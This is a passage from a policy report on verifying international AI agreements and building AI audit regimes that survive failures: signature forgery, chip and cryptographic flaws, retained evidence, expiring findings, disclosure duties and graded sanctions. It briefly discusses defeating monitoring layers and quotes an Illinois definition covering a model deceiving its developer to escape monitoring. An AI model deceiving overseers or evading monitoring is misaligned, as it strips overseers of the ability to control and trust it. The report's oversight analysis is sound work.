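One good reason for a state to lose trust would be that the broken layer had revealed a weakness in the others. If the state now thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one fault could defeat both remaining layers, it should expect them to miss about 33 percent of violations. After a clean result, it would still see about a 25 percent chance that the other state was violating the agreement, which might be too high to justify holding back its own AI development. The state's reaction should depend on what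 failed. A design flaw in one company's chips is little evidence of whether employees will report violations, but a flaw in an algorithm that all the monitoring devices use is a reason to doubt every device.

The state would also have to reconsider earlier results, because its rival may have known about the flaw for years. Retained evidence would help it do so. In the working draft's design, network taps give the relying state a hash of all the data they record, while the rival stores the data itself. The relying state can later demand a random sample for testing and use the hashes to confirm that its rival hasn't changed it. If a test turns out to be faulty, the states can run a better one on the old data, provided the rival has kept the data and the taps recorded it correctly.

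History gives some reason to think rivals can tolerate imperfect verification. The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating while the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk was still standing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. It recommends building an incomplete system early, along with the legal authority to close gaps quickly.

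That comparison is less reassuring if a few months of secret AI development could give one side a decisive advantage. A state that believes this might refuse to accept even a 5.8 percent chance of missing a violation. Domestic opponents could also use a public failure to discredit the agreement, whatever the calculated risk.

### Weak chips and weak cryptography

The three technical layers, chips, taps and sensors, would probably all use digital signatures to show that nobody had altered their records. A digital signature is a number that a device calculates from a message and a secret key, and that others can check without knowing the key. If a cheat could forge signatures, it might be able to replace the records from all three layers at once. Whistleblowers could still talk to inspectors in person, but messages they sent over the internet might no longer be safe.

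The hardware that protects the secret keys has a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification in 2020. In 2025, researchers broke more hardware security features, including some that companies use to protect data on computers they don't control. Some of those attacks required physical access, which a government can get at any data center on its own territory.

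Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already made. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing taps or sensors should be much cheaper, which is a strong argument for keeping at least some monitoring devices separate from the AI chips.

Cryptographic algorithms can fail too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the American government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. But the companies now intend to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years as they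 had planned.

The announcement shows how hard it could be for rival states to handle a flaw in technology they both use. The companies told the US government first and did not publish their methods. If the United States and China had already been using the affected algorithms to monitor each other's data centers, the United States would have learned of the problem before China, and China would have had reason to wonder whether the United States had used the flaw to forge records. An agreement could require each state to report flaws in shared equipment promptly, but a state might be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret.

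States therefore need to be able to replace an algorithm without replacing all the equipment that uses it. They would also have to protect old records, for example by signing them again with the new algorithm before anyone can forge the old signatures.

The replacement may also turn out to be weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though it affected no systems in use. One precaution would be to sign each record with two algorithms based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

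Anyone who can install a new algorithm on a verification device might install a malicious one. To avoid this, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes simple taps that nobody can reprogram. Inspectors would have to replace a tap to change its algorithm, which would be slower than a software update, but both states could examine the new device first.

### Responding to ambiguous findings

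Monitoring equipment will sometimes report a mismatch when nobody has cheated. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of computer memory, which found roughly 1 and 30 errors per billion hours. At those rates, a data center running 100,000 chips all year would have about 1 or 26 errors. Repeating a calculation would expose most of these, but software bugs and faulty sensors would cause other discrepancies.

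The working draft on low-trust verification warns that an agreement will soon collapse if states treat every bug as a violation, but that a cheat can pass off real violations as accidents if states accept every claim of a malfunction. The draft recommends that states test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agree on a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was accidental or deliberate.

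Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become steadily more costly:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could resolve many questions, as similar bodies have done in arms control.
2. **Investigate the suspicious site or activity.** Inspectors could interview more people there or test a larger sample of its work. The extra trouble also gives states a reason to avoid careless errors.
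3. **Use more intrusive methods.** The tests could release more than a pass or a fail, or more people could examine the declarations. As a last resort, inspectors might read the rival's code.
4. **Demand a temporary pause.** In an extreme case, a state could turn off some or all of its declared chips while inspectors investigate. This would be very expensive, and it would not stop work at a hidden data center.
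5. **Impose part of the penalty.** Otherwise a state could carry out a large violation as a series of small ones, each too uncertain to punish.

Even clear evidence of a violation may not show whether a company acted alone or with its government's approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations on their own computers and governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reports a company's violation before foreign inspectors find it has some evidence that it was not involved. If it says nothing, its rival has more reason to hold it responsible.

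## Designs for AI audits that keep working after a failure

Rival states would have to design their AI checks almost from nothing, but lawmakers have already started working on rules for audits of AI companies. Three American states and the European Union have rules for developers of the most capable models, and California has also passed two laws about auditors. Most of these rules deal with failures by developers, and very few cover what should happen when an auditor gets something wrong.

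### The rules in December 2026

| Where | Outside audit of frontier developers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Not required | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | No general requirement | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |

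The state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California, New York and EU rules generally make developers assess and disclose their own risks, while Illinois adds an independent check (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). A voluntary EU code of practice also asks developers to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions. The EU's AI Act calls for some audits of quality management, but Davis and colleagues find little guidance in it on who should do them or what they should examine.

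### Retained evidence

When someone shows that an audit finding is wrong, retained evidence lets others work out when the fault began and recheck the remaining findings. For an AI audit, the evidence would include the test questions, the model's original answers, the scoring program, and a record of the exact model version the auditor tested.

California comes closest to requiring this. The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors who check compliance with state law to keep the documents behind each result for at least 10 years. But the auditor holds these records, and the Massachusetts breath-testing laboratory misused its sole control over its own records. A second copy held by someone else would protect against such misuse.

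The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the bill's text before final passage, leaves auditors with much less evidence. It lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove documents, or even to take notes. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. If the report later proved wrong, the developer might hold the only evidence.

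These restrictions are meant to protect trade secrets and security. As a compromise, the auditor could leave the files with the developer but keep a hash of each one. A later auditor could then confirm that the files are the originals. Hashes can't stop a developer from losing a file, so the contract would have to treat a missing file as a failed audit. Developers negotiate these contracts individually and rarely publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether any include such a clause.

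Rerunning a test also requires the old model. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. It is expensive, though, to protect the model from thieves for years after the company has stopped selling it.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. A finding might apply only to one version of a model, with its filters on and no internet access. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that partly blame an update to the control software that went into service without adequate review. An approval that lapsed with each such update would at least have forced a new review.

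Expiry dates also limit how long a faulty test can affect audit findings. If findings expire within a year, no current finding will depend on the test a year after auditors stop using it. Browser makers gained a similar advantage from shorter certificate lifetimes.

The annual audit in Illinois works as a rough expiry date for the previous audit's findings. But a developer that substantially modifies a model between audits has to publish only a new transparency report and does not have to commission a new audit. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to describe what they did not assess and what evidence they could not get, but sets no date after which a finding lapses.

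Frequent renewal would be expensive. At $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit, checking 40 systems once a year would cost $12 million to $24 million, and checking them every three months would cost four times as much. Brundage and colleagues propose saving money by reviewing what changes slowly, such as management, only periodically and automatically monitoring what changes daily. Even so, a company that updates its product every week might rarely have a valid finding, and customers might learn to ignore the lapses.

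### A duty to disclose failures

Prompt disclosure lets relying parties stop using a bad result before it hurts them. It also turns what might have been a closed failure into an open one, and open failures reduced trust much less in the experiments.

The new state reporting duties apply to a narrow set of events. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definition of a critical safety incident, which includes cases where someone is killed or injured because a developer loses control of a model or its weights are stolen. The Illinois bill adds cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. Even if these laws had applied, the breach probably would not have triggered the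 72-hour reporting deadline, because nobody was hurt.

These duties also fall on the developer. If an auditor discovers that its main test never worked, that is not a critical safety incident, and AB 1405 does not explicitly require the auditor to warn anyone. American financial auditors have a stricter rule. If they learn of facts that would have changed an old report, they must press the client to tell the people relying on the report, and if the client refuses, they must notify regulators themselves. AI auditors need the same rule more than they need a shorter deadline.

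Much of what developers report will stay secret. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 2029, Illinois officials will give the legislature and governor an annual summary with anonymized totals. These totals would show how common incidents are, but a hospital choosing an AI system needs to know whether the audit finding it relies on is still valid. The regulator could publish a list of withdrawn findings without giving reasons, which would reveal few secrets.

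### Auditors who can replace one another

If there are several auditors, relying parties can turn to another when one fails. Brundage and colleagues want to increase the number of auditors quickly, and propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. They also propose that people wait before moving from an auditor to a developer, or from a developer to an auditor.

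No state requires a developer to have a second auditor. Illinois requires one audit a year, and its bill bars any payment that depends on the result. New York may provide another kind of backup. Shanklin (2026), in *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*, reports that a state research center will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it. A developer can't choose a public tester or threaten to stop paying it. However, the center would need staff who can keep up with the companies.

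A replacement auditor must be able to read the old auditor's records, which is easier if everyone uses the same file formats. But common formats can easily lead auditors to use the same tests, and a flaw in a shared test can make them all miss the same problem. *SB 813*, the second California law, directs the state to align its criteria for auditors with existing standards so that results are comparable. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also calls for avoiding duplicate audits where possible, which saves money but removes the second opinion.

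Two states that require different tests are less likely to miss the same problem, although separate standards raise costs. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both of California's AI auditing laws because separate state standards could fragment regulation, while OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

AB 1405 may help people find out which auditors share a method. Each auditor must give the state its standard procedure and the basis for any claims about its accuracy, and the state will publish both. But auditors can black out trade secrets, and they may most want to hide the test itself.

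### Graded sanctions

Browser makers learned to restrict a certificate authority without removing it. Regulators of AI auditors have fewer choices so far. By 2028, California must write procedures for suspending or terminating the "independent verification organizations" that SB 813 lets it designate. The grounds include false statements, conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity and inadequate documentation. AB 1405 lets the state remove an auditor from its registry, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

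Fines are another graded sanction, but these laws impose them on developers. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the same maximums for New York. On November 17, the New York attorney general announced a unit to enforce that state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

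A narrower penalty would often fit the fault better. If there were reliable records of which tests an auditor used and when, a regulator could bar the auditor from one kind of test, or accept only the findings it made up to a certain date.

Sudden penalties can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial startup that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. A company that relies on an AI system could have a similar problem if the system's audit became void overnight. Giving the company a month to adjust would help, but a possibly dangerous system would keep running in the meantime.

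### Who audits the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Its inspectors review samples of each large firm's audits every year and of smaller firms' audits at least every three years. If they find weak quality controls, the board publishes its criticism only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem within 12 months. Firms must keep their working papers for seven years so that inspectors can examine them.

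Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit body for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund and publish assessments of auditors' quality.

California's version is weaker. An earlier draft of SB 813, analyzed by the California State Assembly, would have created a dedicated commission. The final law gives the job to an existing agency, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the resulting framework as voluntary. From 2029, AB 1405 requires the agency to register auditors and allows it to investigate complaints, except those against licensed accountants, which go to a different board. The agency has no duty to inspect auditors routinely, so faults that nobody complains about could last for years.

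Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. The Chamber's witness warned that, because the field has no objective standards, a registry "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". Buyers may well treat a registration number as a seal of approval, even though the law requires the state to post a notice that it isn't one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

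A supervisor can test auditors before there is agreement on how they should work. It could train a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to several auditors, and publish how many noticed the misbehavior. If the supervisor waited for mature standards, it would also lose the record of mistakes that people could use to write those standards.

Supervisors can fail too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after some of its staff used leaked information about which audits the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, would inspect. Faults planted to test AI auditors would likewise be useless if the auditors knew where to look.

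### Forty systems and one wrong finding

An invented example shows how much these features could save. Forty AI systems have current audit findings. One that its audit had cleared turns out to help users build weapons. Investigators discover that a bug in the auditor's software kept some test questions from reaching the model.

Suppose one auditor checked 40 AI systems, the developers hold the audit records, and a bug is later found in the auditor's tests. Outsiders can't tell when the bug appeared or which audits it affected, so all 40 findings are in doubt.

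Now suppose four auditors checked 10 systems each, and an outside archive holds their test programs and the models' answers. The archive shows that the auditor responsible installed the faulty version on June 1 and has issued three findings since then, including the wrong one, so only those three are in doubt. The other three auditors could each redo one. At the price of a basic audit, this would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in total, compared with $12 million to $24 million for redoing all 40.

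The advantage shrinks if all four auditors bought the same test from the same contractor. Suppose each installed the faulty version on June 1 and has issued three findings since.

| Arrangement | Findings in doubt if developers hold the records | Findings in doubt if an outside archive dates the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 40 | 12 |
| Four auditors with different tests | 10 | 3 |
| Four auditors with the same test | 40 | 12 |

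Four auditors who use the same test do no better than one. The archive still saves 28 findings in that case, because it shows when the fault began regardless of who used the test. If a regime can adopt either multiple auditors or the archive, but not both, the choice is close when the auditors use different tests, but the archive is safer when nobody knows whether the tests really differ.

The count of three is slightly low. An auditor that installed new software without checking it may have been careless before June, so its seven older findings deserve a little less confidence too. The systems may also share a weakness. Davis and colleagues point out that a few companies supply the models inside millions of other products. If 25 of the 40 systems used the same underlying model, and their auditors all relied on one finding about it, an error in that finding would cast doubt on all 25, however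 many auditors there were.

### Whether tolerance makes auditors careless

An auditor who expects to lose only three findings after a mistake has less reason to avoid mistakes. Suppose that skipping a check saves $100,000 per audit and adds a 1 percent chance of an exposed failure. If a failure would destroy the auditor's $50 million business, the expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the auditor saves. If the auditor would only have to redo three audits at $600,000 each, the expected loss is $18,000, so skipping the check is profitable.

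But relying parties can keep an auditor's sound findings and still punish the auditor. In this example, any penalty that brings the total cost of a failure above $10 million would make the check worth doing. A regulator could even close the firm, and its sound findings would remain in the archive. The maximum fines in New York and Illinois are well below $10 million.

Severe penalties create another problem, because an auditor that discovers its own mistake may hide it. If it cares only about money, it will disclose the mistake when

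penalty for a disclosed failure < chance of getting caught × penalty for a concealed failure

If a third of hidden mistakes come to light, the penalty for hiding a mistake must be more than three times the penalty for disclosing it to give auditors a reason to disclose. If only 5 percent come to light, it must be more than 20 times as large. Random inspections raise the chance of getting caught, so a regulator can be fairly lenient toward auditors who confess.

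Disclosing mistakes also makes honest auditors look worse. Suppose two auditors each make 10 mistakes a year, and one discloses all 10 while only one of the other's becomes public. Customers who compare the number of publicly known mistakes will choose the less open auditor. Requiring all auditors to disclose their mistakes helps, as does publishing how well each one detects deliberately planted faults, because neither relies on voluntary disclosure.

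### When a regime should collapse

A regime may survive every failure only because each one looks small when studied alone. The gas pump inspectors in Los Angeles kept using the test that the 1998 fraud had defeated. If auditors can always trace a failure to one date and one program, they may never have to ask whether their audits work at all.

Suppose that 10 percent of AI systems are dangerous and that auditors never raise false alarms. If auditors miss 20 percent of the dangerous systems, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If they miss 80 percent, the chance is still 8 percent, so customers learn almost nothing from the audit. The audit could do harm if customers dropped other precautions because of it. It could also help a careless company in court, because SB 813 makes an audit under a recognized standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits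 over harm from AI systems. Customers would be better off without such a regime, and resilient design would only make it last longer.

One safeguard is to decide in advance how many failures are too many. If auditors claim that only 1 percent of their findings are wrong, the chance of three or more unrelated errors among a year's 40 findings is less than 1 percent. Three such errors would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the claim, however convincingly the auditors explained each one. The rule works only if someone looks for errors, because a regime with no planted tests and little disclosure might never find three.

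Abandoning the regime would also discard some findings that were probably sound, and developers might go unchecked for years while somebody built a replacement. Governments kept the IAEA after it missed Iraq's nuclear program partly because they had no other inspectorate. AI regulators could avoid being left without an alternative by paying for a second group of testers, such as New York's research center, before they need one.
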